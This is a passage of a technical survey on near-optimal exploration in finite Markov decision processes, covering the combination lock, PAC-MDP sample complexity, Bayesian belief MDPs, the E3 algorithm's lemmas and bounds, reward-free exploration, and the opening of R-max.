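# Known State-Action MDPs: Near-Optimal Exploration from E3 and R-max to Bayesian Models

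## The exploration problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, observes what happens, and receives a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start it does not know what its actions do and can find out only by trying them, but every trial takes time it could have used for the best action it has found so far. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

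The known state-action MDP is a model of the environment that helps an agent manage the trade-off between exploration and exploitation with a provable guarantee. The agent trusts its data about the actions it has tried often enough and assigns an optimistic value to everything else. Kearns and Singh (2002) built the first version for their algorithm E3 in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, and Brafman and Tennenholtz simplified it in R-max. Later algorithms used a probabilistic belief to determine what counts as known. All of this work relies on a few definitions.

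### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $T(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a mean reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair $(s,a)$ is one action taken in one state, and the agent gathers data about each pair. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which loses no generality because any bounded rewards can be rescaled. The agent always sees which state it is in, but it does not know $T$ or $R$.

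A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a map $a = \pi(s)$ from states to actions. Its value at $s$ is the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_1 = s\right].$$

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no value can exceed that figure. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the cap is 10. The Q-value is the value of taking some action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards:

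$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

A star marks the best achievable value. Since the best an agent can do in a state is to take the best action there and go on behaving optimally, the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ can solve this equation by planning, without any exploration. One planning method is value iteration, which starts with any guess for $V^*$, uses the right-hand side to compute a new estimate, and repeats with that estimate until the values converge.

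How far ahead does such an agent need to look? Everything after step $H$ contributes at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ to the value. Kearns and Singh ask when this tail falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and find that it is enough to take

$$H \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

when rewards are at most 1. This is the horizon. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it comes to 47 steps, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ to 691. People often quote it as $1/(1-\gamma)$ and leave out the logarithm.

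### The combination lock

The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. This can work very badly, as in a small MDP whose states form a chain from 0 to $n$. In each state, one action moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to the start, and only reaching the last state gives a reward. Langford calls this MDP a key lock in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, but it is more commonly called a combination lock.

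Suppose the agent picks between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. Write $E_k$ for the average number of steps until it first makes $k$ correct moves in a row. To get there it must first make $k-1$ in a row and then take one more step, which half the time succeeds and half the time puts it back at the start. So $E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \frac{1}{2}E_k$, or $E_k = 2E_{k-1} + 2$, and with $E_0 = 0$ this gives

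$$E_n = 2^{n+1} - 2.$$

For a lock of 10 links that is 2,046 steps. For 30 links it is about 2.1 billion.

The lock itself is not difficult, and the coin-tosser struggles because it makes no use of what it has seen. An agent could instead remember what each action did and always walk to the nearest action it has not tried. At worst, it picks the wrong action first in every state, goes back to the start, walks up the chain again and takes the right one. Link $i$ (counting from zero) then takes $i + 2$ steps, and the total is $2n + n(n-1)/2$, which is 65 steps for 10 links and 495 for 30.

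Adding greedy steps to random exploration does not help. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that currently looks best, except for a small fraction of steps when it picks at random. The lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* consider a case where all estimates start at zero and the agent defaults to the action that leads back. If it explores on one step in ten, it moves forward with probability 0.05, so a run of 10 correct moves takes on average $20^{10}$ attempts, about ten trillion. Liu and Brunskill (2018) explain that for a very long time the greedy steps undo any progress the random steps make.

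Random exploration can be very slow even when mistakes don't send the agent back to the start. Whitehead (1991) studied environments in which every action can be undone and a mistake moves the agent only one step further from the goal. Until it finds its first reward, a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero has no reason to prefer any action, so it performs a random walk. If random actions lead away from the goal even slightly more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. With 55 per cent of actions leading away and 45 per cent towards, the search soon becomes impractical as the depth increases. Whitehead's example is a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Random exploration is good enough in some MDPs, and Liu and Brunskill set out to find conditions under which it is. But those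 conditions concern the environment, which the agent does not know yet.

Q-learning illustrates what the older theory offered, because it has a well-known convergence theorem. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and, after each step, moves it a little towards $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$, where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the new state. The estimates converge to the optimal Q-values provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. As Kearns and Singh point out, the theorem is asymptotic and gives no strategy for ensuring those infinitely many visits. Later work supplied strategies, for instance taking random actions at a rate that decays with the number of visits to a state, and proved that they converge as well. All of these results hold on the 30-link lock despite a delay of two billion steps, because they only describe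 what happens in the limit.

An early result suggested that the remedy might be simple. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that exploration no longer takes exponential time if the designer penalizes each action or merely changes the initial value estimates. If all estimates start at zero and every step gives a reward of −1, the initial estimates are optimistic. An action's estimate falls below zero once the agent has tried it, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero, so a purely greedy agent seeks out untried actions.

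### Counting bad steps

A guarantee for a finite run needs a quantity to count, and total reward is awkward under discounting. Kearns and Singh observe that an agent judged on its long-run average can make up for "youthful mistakes", whereas discounting gives the early steps most of the weight, so the loss is permanent. They therefore judge the agent from its current state, with discounting restarted at that point.

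Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a count over the whole run. At time $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$. Treat the learning algorithm, with everything it has seen so far and everything it would go on to do, as one large policy $\mathcal{A}_t$. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps at which

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon.$$

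The left-hand side depends on the agent's future behaviour, including any exploration. A step can therefore count as bad even if its action was right, because the agent would choose poor actions over the next twenty steps.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its sample complexity of exploration stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm "efficient PAC-MDP" only if its memory and computation per step are also polynomial. The bound on bad steps does not depend on how long the agent runs. Coin-tossing is not PAC-MDP because, on a lock with $n$ links and a horizon long enough for the prize to matter from the start, the agent acts badly for a number of steps exponential in $n$, while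 every quantity in the polynomial grows only modestly with $n$.

Strehl and colleagues state that the definition does not limit when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly. Bad steps can come late, after a long stretch of good behaviour, and a step that loses slightly more than $\varepsilon$ counts the same as a disastrous one. The definition also compares the agent only with what is achievable from its current state. Kakade notes that the agent need not end up with a good policy for every state, only for those it happens to visit. If an agent walks through a one-way door into a room with no rewards, none of its later steps count as bad, because no policy could do better from inside the room.

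### Beliefs about the environment

A PAC-MDP algorithm has to work for any MDP of the given size. Often the designer knows more than the size and considers some MDPs more likely than others. A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over the possible MDPs. It begins as the prior, and after each observation the agent updates it by Bayes' rule to get the posterior.

A toy example illustrates the terms. An agent has one state and two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability one half to each possibility. Let the discount factor be $\gamma = 0.9$.

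One way to plan is to average the hypotheses and treat the average as the truth. The result is the mean MDP, with rewards and transitions

$$R_b(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) R_\theta(s,a), \qquad P_b(s'|s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) P_\theta(s'|s,a),$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possible MDPs. In the mean MDP the right button pays 0.5, so the agent presses left for ever and collects $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of planning myopic: the agent updates its belief as experience comes in, but it plans as though the belief would never change again. Here it never presses the right button, so it never learns anything either. The mean MDP can also look unlike any environment the agent might actually be in. If the agent has no idea which action moves it forward in each state of a combination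 lock, then in the mean MDP both actions move it forward half the time, though every possible lock is deterministic.

The alternative is to plan for the learning as well. In the belief MDP a state is a pair $(s,b)$ made up of the physical state and the current belief. A step changes both, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_b(s'|s,a) \left[ R_b(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s',b') \right],$$

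where $b'$ is the posterior after the observation. The equation for the mean MDP is identical except that $b$ stays where it was. In the toy case, one press of the right button settles the matter. Half the time it pays and the agent stays with it, for a total of 10. Half the time it pays nothing and the agent goes back to the left button, for $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. The average is 7.7, so pressing right is correct, and no separate rule for exploration was needed to see it.

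A policy that is optimal in the belief MDP is Bayes-optimal. It maximises expected reward averaged over the belief, but it need not be optimal for the true MDP (*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, 2011). An agent told in advance which hypothesis holds would average 8 on the two buttons, 0.3 more than the Bayes-optimal agent, which has to learn this by acting.

The gap can be much wider. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the right button gives a reward of 10. The agent that plans in the mean MDP tries the button only if $p$ is above 0.6, and the Bayes-optimal agent tries it only if $p$ is above about 0.13. If $p$ is 0.1 and the button does give 10, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it and receives 6 instead of 10 at every step, forever. It takes an unlimited number of bad steps by Kakade's count, even though it acts optimally given its prior. The meaning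 of "near-optimal" therefore depends on the comparator, which may be the best policy for the true MDP or the Bayes-optimal policy.

The belief MDP for two hypotheses and one informative button takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but in general it is enormous. A common prior for an unknown MDP stores the belief as a table of counts, one for each triple $(s,a,s')$, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching count. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of reachable belief-MDP states after $t$ steps at $|S|^t$, which is about 95 trillion for five physical states and twenty steps. Some histories lead to the same counts and can be merged, but Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, still find that the belief MDP of even a very small MDP soon becomes unmanageable. The agent also cannot count on reusing earlier computations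 because, as Sorg and colleagues note, an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to a previous belief.

Complexity results also suggest that exact planning in an unknown MDP is hard. An unknown MDP with a prior is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state. The hidden part in this case is which MDP the agent is in. Planning over a finite horizon in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Brice and Chatterjee (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, proved that the problem stays in that class when an adversary picks the starting environment. Over an infinite horizon it is undecidable, a result that *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) credits to Madani, Hanks and Condon. These theorems cover POMDPs in general, and planning may be easier when the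 hidden part never changes. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, tie the difficulty to how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather the information that would remove the uncertainty. Exact solutions are known for special classes such as the multi-armed bandit, a one-state problem much like the two buttons, but nobody has a practical exact method for MDPs in general.

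An agent can explore efficiently by modeling what it knows and giving the rest an optimistic value. The state-action pairs it has tried often enough form the known set $K$, where it uses its estimated transitions and rewards. Every pair outside $K$ leads to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, with a value at least as high as the pair's true value; $1/(1-\gamma)$ is always high enough. The agent solves this MDP, which is hardly larger than the original, and follows the resulting plan. If the plan keeps the agent inside $K$, it must be close to optimal in the true MDP, because the model is accurate there and the agent has passed up exits whose value it overestimated. Otherwise, the agent gains a sample it was missing, which can happen only a limited number of times because each pair needs a limited number of samples to join $K$. On the combination lock, where one try of each action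 is enough, such an agent always heads for the nearest untried action and opens the 30-link lock in at most 495 steps.

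## E3: known states and the first polynomial guarantee

E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, was the first algorithm proven to learn near-optimal behavior in a general MDP in a polynomial number of steps. Kearns and Singh (1998) introduced it in the conference paper *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynominal Time*, and the journal version followed in 2002. Fiechter had proved finite bounds a few years earlier, but only for discounted rewards and only for an agent that could reset to a start state at any time. An E3 agent learns in one unbroken run without resets, so it has to make its own way to any state where it needs data.

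The agent builds a model of the part of the environment it has seen often, and it may stop long before the model covers the whole environment. Kearns and Singh write $N$ for the number of states and attach rewards to states instead of state-action pairs, with means between 0 and $R_{\max}$. They treat the number of actions as a constant, so it does not appear in their bounds.

### Balanced wandering

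When the agent is in a state it does not know well, it takes the action it has tried least often there and breaks ties at random. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. The agent records the average reward in the state and how often each action led to each next state. After enough visits, it counts the state as known and no longer uses balanced wandering there.

Suppose each state becomes known after $m$ visits. The $N$ states can receive at most $N(m-1)$ visits while all are still unknown, so by the pigeonhole principle some state becomes known by step $N(m-1)+1$ of balanced wandering. Each state accounts for at most $m$ wandering steps, so the total is at most $Nm$. With 10 states and $m = 100$, the first state becomes known by wandering step 991 and the last by wandering step 1,000, even if other activities interrupt the wandering.

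The number of visits Kearns and Singh require is

$$m_{\text{known}} = O\left(\left(\frac{N\,T\,G_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^4 \mathrm{Var}_{\max} \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return over $T$ steps, which is at most $R_{\max}$ if the return is an average per step and at most $T R_{\max}$ if it is a discounted sum. The tolerated loss is $\varepsilon$, the allowed probability of failure is $\delta$, and $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the reward in any state. The formula can't be taken literally when rewards are deterministic, because $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is then zero and the formula gives zero required visits, although the agent still has to estimate the transitions.

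The fourth power arises because estimating a probability to within $\eta$ takes about $1/\eta^2$ samples, and the proof requires $\eta$ to be of order $(\varepsilon/(N T G_{\max}))^2$. For 10 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards of at most 1, the horizon is 47 steps and no return exceeds 10. The main term is then $(10 \cdot 47 \cdot 10/0.1)^4$, or about $5 \times 10^{18}$ visits to every state. Kearns and Singh remark that they made no serious attempt to keep the bound small, and that an implementation would probably do far better.

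### The known-state MDP

Let $K$ be the set of known states. The known-state MDP, $M_K$, contains these states and one extra state $s_0$. Transitions between known states have the same probabilities as in the true MDP $M$, and every other transition leads to $s_0$, which is absorbing and has reward 0. Suppose an action leads to a known state with probability 0.7, to a state the agent has visited twice with probability 0.2, and to a state it has never seen with probability 0.1. In $M_K$ the action leads to the known state with probability 0.7 and to $s_0$ with probability 0.3.

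The agent computes an estimate $\hat{M}_K$ of $M_K$ from its counts. This estimate differs from the true environment because its probabilities are slightly off and everything outside $K$ is collapsed into $s_0$.

The collapse can only lower a policy's return. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* proves this by splitting the run at the first step outside $K$. $M_K$ and $M$ are identical up to that step, and afterward rewards are zero in $M_K$ and at least zero in $M$. (The note works with costs, so its $s_0$ has the maximum cost instead.) A policy with a high return in $M_K$ therefore has at least that return in the true MDP. Assigning zero value to unknown states is pessimistic, and E3 gets its optimism from a second plan with different rewards, whereas the later R-max needs only one optimistic model.

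### The Simulation Lemma

The other difference is estimation error, which Kearns and Singh handle with their Simulation Lemma. If every transition probability and mean reward in a model $\hat{M}$ is within $\eta$ of its true value, with $\eta$ of order $(\varepsilon/(N T G_{\max}))^2$, then the $T$-step return of a policy in $\hat{M}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its return in $M$. In the discounted case this holds for every policy, and for its infinite-horizon value too if $T$ is at least the horizon. In the undiscounted case it holds for policies whose average return gets close to its long-run value within about $T$ steps.

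Rare transitions make the proof awkward. If a transition has probability 0.001 and the model puts it at 0.002, the error is tiny, yet every path through that transition is twice as likely in the model as in reality. Kearns and Singh therefore choose a cut-off $\beta$ and treat transitions with probability at most $\beta$ separately. At most $N$ such transitions leave each state under the chosen action, so a walk of $T$ steps crosses one with probability at most $\beta N T$. In $M$ these walks contribute at most $\beta N T G_{\max}$ to the return, and in $\hat{M}$ at most $(\eta + \beta) N T G_{\max}$. However badly the model handles them, they shift the return by no more than

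$$(\eta + 2\beta)\, N T G_{\max}.$$

On all other paths, every step has a probability above $\beta$, so an error of $\eta$ is a relative error of at most $\eta/\beta$. Over $T$ steps, the model's probability for a path is the true probability times a factor between $(1-\eta/\beta)^T$ and $(1+\eta/\beta)^T$. This error is acceptable if $\eta/\beta$ is at most about $\varepsilon/(4 T G_{\max})$.

$\beta$ must be small for the rare walks and much larger than $\eta$ for the others. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\eta}$ satisfies both requirements. The first bound is then at most $3\sqrt{\eta}\, N T G_{\max}$, which is at most $\varepsilon/4$ when $\eta \le (\varepsilon/(12 N T G_{\max}))^2$. The square in the lemma comes from this choice of $\beta$.

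Later versions avoid it by measuring the error of a whole next-state distribution at once. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest sum of absolute differences between the true and modelled distributions, and $\epsilon_R$ the largest error in a mean reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the version now standard is

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

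The proof applies the Bellman equation once in each MDP and bounds the difference by a one-step error plus $\gamma$ times the same difference a step later. The permitted error is now proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. In the example with 10 states, if the agent knows the rewards, each probability may be off by about 0.0002, compared with about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ in the original lemma. This reduces $1/\eta^2$ from $5 \times 10^{18}$ to about 20 million.

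This version is still loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1, as Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_T = 0.1$ and exact rewards it gives a maximum error of 495, although no value can exceed 100. The recursion lets the model misplace another $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the state distribution the two MDPs still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ remains. Summing over time gives

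$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\left(2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\right)},$$

which is about 83 for the same numbers.

No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the true MDP, both states always lead back to themselves, and the first gives reward 1 and the second 0. The model's only transition error is a probability $\epsilon_T/2$ of moving from the first state to the second at each step. This acts as extra discounting, replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)$.

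E3 gains very little from the tight bound. The standard bound is its first-order expansion, so the two nearly agree when errors are small, as E3 requires. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerated value error of 1, the tight bound allows $\epsilon_T$ to be only 1 per cent larger. The improvement matters more for crude models, such as those that lump many states together.

Since 2024 researchers have mostly changed the assumptions of the lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the tightness result to justify working on the objective for fitting the model instead. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) replaces the largest error anywhere with the errors along the policy's path, each weighted by the number of steps left, plus a noise term with mean zero. *Long-Horizon Model-Based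 Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the whole history, including learning algorithms.

### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

With an accurate model of $K$, the agent can work out how much it can earn without leaving. It cannot tell from this whether it would earn more elsewhere, since it has too little data about the rest. The Explore or Exploit Lemma gets around the problem. For any known starting state, any $T$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at least one of the following holds:

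- Some policy has a $T$-step return in $M_K$ within $\alpha$ of the best $T$-step return in the true MDP.
- Some policy reaches $s_0$ within $T$ steps with probability above $\alpha/G_{\max}$.

To prove it, take the policy $\pi^*$ with the best $T$-step return $U^*$ in the true MDP. If it comes within $\alpha$ of $U^*$ in $M_K$ as well, the first statement is true. Otherwise, sort its possible paths in the true MDP into those that stay in $K$ for all $T$ steps and those that leave. The paths that stay have the same probabilities and rewards in $M_K$, so together they contribute no more than the return of $\pi^*$ in $M_K$, which is below $U^* - \alpha$. The paths that leave must make up the difference:

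$$\alpha < \sum_{p\ \text{leaves}\ K} \Pr(p)\, G(p) \le G_{\max} \Pr(\pi^*\ \text{leaves}\ K),$$

where $G(p)$ is the return along path $p$. Dividing by $G_{\max}$ gives the second statement.

For example, if no return exceeds 10 and staying inside $K$ would lower the optimal policy's expected return by more than 1, then the optimal policy $\pi^*$ must leave $K$ in more than one run out of ten. Without knowing $\pi^*$, the agent can search its own model for the policy most likely to leave $K$. That policy leaves $K$ at least as often as $\pi^*$ does, up to model error.

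The combination lock from the previous section illustrates both halves. Suppose the agent knows the first 20 states of the 30-link lock. The known part gives no reward, so every policy has a return of zero in $M_K$. If the horizon is long enough for the lock's reward to matter, the optimal policy has to leave the known states, and the agent can compute from its model that moving up the chain is certain to reach $s_0$ within 20 steps.

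### Two plans from one model

In a known state the agent solves two planning problems, both using the transitions of $\hat{M}_K$. The first uses the estimated rewards, with 0 at $s_0$, and gives an exploitation policy. The second sets the reward to $R_{\max}$ at $s_0$ and 0 everywhere else, and gives an exploration policy. Value iteration solves each problem by working backwards from step $T$, which takes on the order of $N^2 T$ operations. Each policy may choose different actions in the same state depending on how many steps are left.

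The second problem rewards every step spent in $s_0$, so its optimal policy is not always the one most likely to reach $s_0$. A policy with a small chance of arriving immediately can have a higher expected reward than one that is certain to arrive at the last step. The policy that value iteration finds may therefore have an escape probability up to a factor of $T$ below the best. Giving the reward only at the final step would remove this factor, but the bound is polynomial either way.

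Kearns and Singh first assume that the agent knows the optimal return. If the exploitation policy's return in $\hat{M}_K$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimal return, the agent exploits. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for $T$ steps and, by the lemma with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, leaves $K$ with probability at least $\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$. As soon as it enters an unknown state, it resumes balanced wandering.

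An agent that does not know the optimal return can decide whether to explore by first computing the probability that its exploration plan reaches $s_0$. If the probability is at least $\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$, it explores. Otherwise it exploits, and the lemma guarantees that the exploitation policy is close to optimal. The drawback is that the agent explores everything it can reach with reasonable probability before it exploits at all, even if it found an excellent policy early.

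As a practical compromise, Kearns and Singh suggest exploring with a probability that falls over time, such as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. This resembles ε-greedy exploration, except that the agent commits to a whole plan for reaching an unknown state instead of taking a single random action.

The number of steps follows from the lemmas. In the worst case every state has to become known, which takes $N m_{\text{known}}$ steps of balanced wandering. Each attempted exploration yields at least one such step with probability $\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$ or more, so by a Chernoff bound about $(G_{\max}/\varepsilon)\, N \log(N/\delta)\, m_{\text{known}}$ attempts are enough. An attempt lasts $T$ steps, and the total in the discounted case is

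$$O\left(\frac{N T G_{\max}}{\varepsilon} \log\frac{N}{\delta}\; m_{\text{known}}\right).$$

Together with the formula for $m_{\text{known}}$, this makes the number of steps grow with the fifth power of $N T G_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The agent may still draw misleading samples in a known state or go through a long series of failed explorations. In the undiscounted case, its exploitation may also earn less than expected. Kearns and Singh assign a failure probability of $\delta/3$ to each of these three possibilities.

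### What the theorem guarantees

In the discounted case the agent eventually halts. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it does so in some state $i$ and outputs a policy $\hat{\pi}$ with

$$V^{\hat{\pi}}(i) \ge V^*(i) - \varepsilon,$$

after a number of actions and an amount of computation polynomial in $N$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}$. The guarantee holds for state $i$ only. If the agent continues and arrives in another state, $\hat{\pi}$ may be poor there, and it has to plan again. Kakade's count of bad steps, by contrast, covers every step of a run that never ends.

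The undiscounted case requires more care, because the agent has to earn a high average reward per step and some policies take a very long time to reach one. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with two states and a single action. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second with a small probability, say 0.001 per step. The agent then stays in the second state and receives a large reward at every step. The long-run average is high, but the agent waits about 1,000 steps for its first reward, and no algorithm can shorten the wait.

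They therefore define the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time of a policy as the smallest $T$ such that, from every starting state, the expected average reward over any period of $T$ steps or more is within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's long-run average. It can be much shorter than the usual mixing time, which measures how long the distribution over states takes to settle. A policy that quickly enters a group of states with equal rewards has a short return mixing time, even if the distribution within the group takes a long time to settle.

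E3 competes with all policies whose return mixing time is at most $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average reward it actually receives exceeds the best long-run average among those policies minus $\varepsilon$, after a number of steps polynomial in $N$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $R_{\max}$. For $T = 100$, the comparison includes a policy that earns 0.5 per step from the start, but not one that earns 1 per step only after 10,000 steps. To outweigh its exploration, the agent must exploit on the order of $G_{\max}/\varepsilon$ times as often as it explores, which multiplies the bound by another factor of $G_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

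The designer does not have to choose $T$ in advance, because the agent can run the algorithm for $T = 1$, then $T = 2$, and so on. If a run with parameter $T$ takes $P(T)$ steps, the runs from $1$ to $T$ together take at most $T \cdot P(T)$ steps, which is still polynomial.

The undiscounted theorem also assumes that each policy has the same long-run average reward from every starting state. Without this assumption, Kearns and Singh judge each policy by its average reward from its worst starting state, which gives the algorithm a much lower target if the MDP contains traps.

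### Exploration without rewards

The exploration plan ignores the rewards of known states. An agent that only ever followed this plan would end up with a model of everything it can reach with reasonable probability, and could then plan for any reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as a separate problem. The agent explores for a number of episodes without seeing rewards, then receives a reward function and has to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from the data it already has. With high probability, it must succeed for every possible reward function. One application is reward design by trial and error, where an ordinary algorithm would have to collect new data after each change to the reward function.

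Unlike in E3's setting, every episode here lasts $H$ steps, after which a new one begins. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and transition probabilities may depend on the step within the episode. Jin and colleagues first analyse an algorithm called ZeroRmax, which gives a reward of 0 in known states and 1 in unknown ones. They present it as a variant of R-max, but its rewards match those of E3's second planning problem up to scale. Their analysis requires about $H^{11} S^2 A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, a number that also grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the permitted failure probability.

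Their main algorithm does better by learning to reach each state separately. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies picked at random from all those it has found. The analysis can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they barely affect the value of any policy. For the remaining states, this sampling reaches each state-action pair with probability at least $1/(2SAH)$ times the highest probability that any policy achieves. The main term in the number of episodes is $H^5 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$.

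Jin and colleagues also proved that any reward-free algorithm needs on the order of $H^2 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $S$ more than when the agent knows the reward function from the start. The extra factor arises when an action leads to one of many next states with nearly equal probabilities. An agent that knows the reward function only has to estimate the expected value of the next state. If the agent gets the reward function later, any group of next states could turn out to be the valuable one, so it has to estimate the whole distribution.

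Another approach is to visit all states as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of the visits. Jin and colleagues calculate that a number of samples growing with $S^5$ is enough for this method, and say that a sharper analysis might reduce this number.

Later work closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. In 2021, Ménard and colleagues reduced the number of episodes to about $H^3 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$. Ridel and Cohen (2026) then proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that this is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions depend on the step. They also study an easier problem in which the reward comes from a class of polynomial size that the agent knows in advance, and the optimal rate falls to $H^3 S A/\varepsilon^2$. Li and colleagues had already achieved this rate, but only for very small $\varepsilon$, because a second term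 in their bound dominates otherwise. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs $\varepsilon$ below about $10^{-7}$ to reach the optimal rate, while 0.01 is small enough for Ridel and Cohen's.

These results apply to MDPs with few enough states to list. For larger ones, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a separate line of work that learns a compact representation of the optimal policies for all reward functions. *SUN* (2026) is closer to E3 because its agent selects a goal state and then follows a learned policy to reach it.

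Many agents can also explore in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and pool their data after every round. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) study how many rounds this takes in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*. Their algorithm needs $H$ rounds, one for each step of the episode, and a polynomial number of agents. Each round uses what was learned about earlier steps to plan routes to the states at the next step. With only $\rho < H$ rounds, the number of agents must be at least of order $A^{H/\rho}/\rho$. For two actions, 30 steps and a single round, that is about a billion agents, because no agent can use what the others find and each has to guess the combination of the lock.

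## R-max: one optimistic model in place of two

An E3 agent makes two plans from its model, one for earning reward and one for reaching unknown states, and must choose which to follow. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces them with a single plan. A conference version, *R-MAX*, appeared in 2001. In the agent's model, every state-action pair it has not tried often enough gives the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and leads to a fictitious state where the agent receives $R_{\max}$ forever. The agent computes the best policy in this model and follows it.

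Optimism of this kind was already common. Brafman and Tennenholtz mention a 1996 survey that listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques" and a textbook that called it a simple trick. They proved that it leads to near-optimal average reward in polynomial time in a setting more general than an MDP.

### An opponent who controls the exits

That setting is the two-player zero-sum stochastic game. In each state the agent and an opponent act at the same time, and their actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Whatever one player gains, the other loses. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. Stochastic games are also useful without a real opponent, when designers would rather plan for the worst case than assume that the environment follows fixed probabilities.

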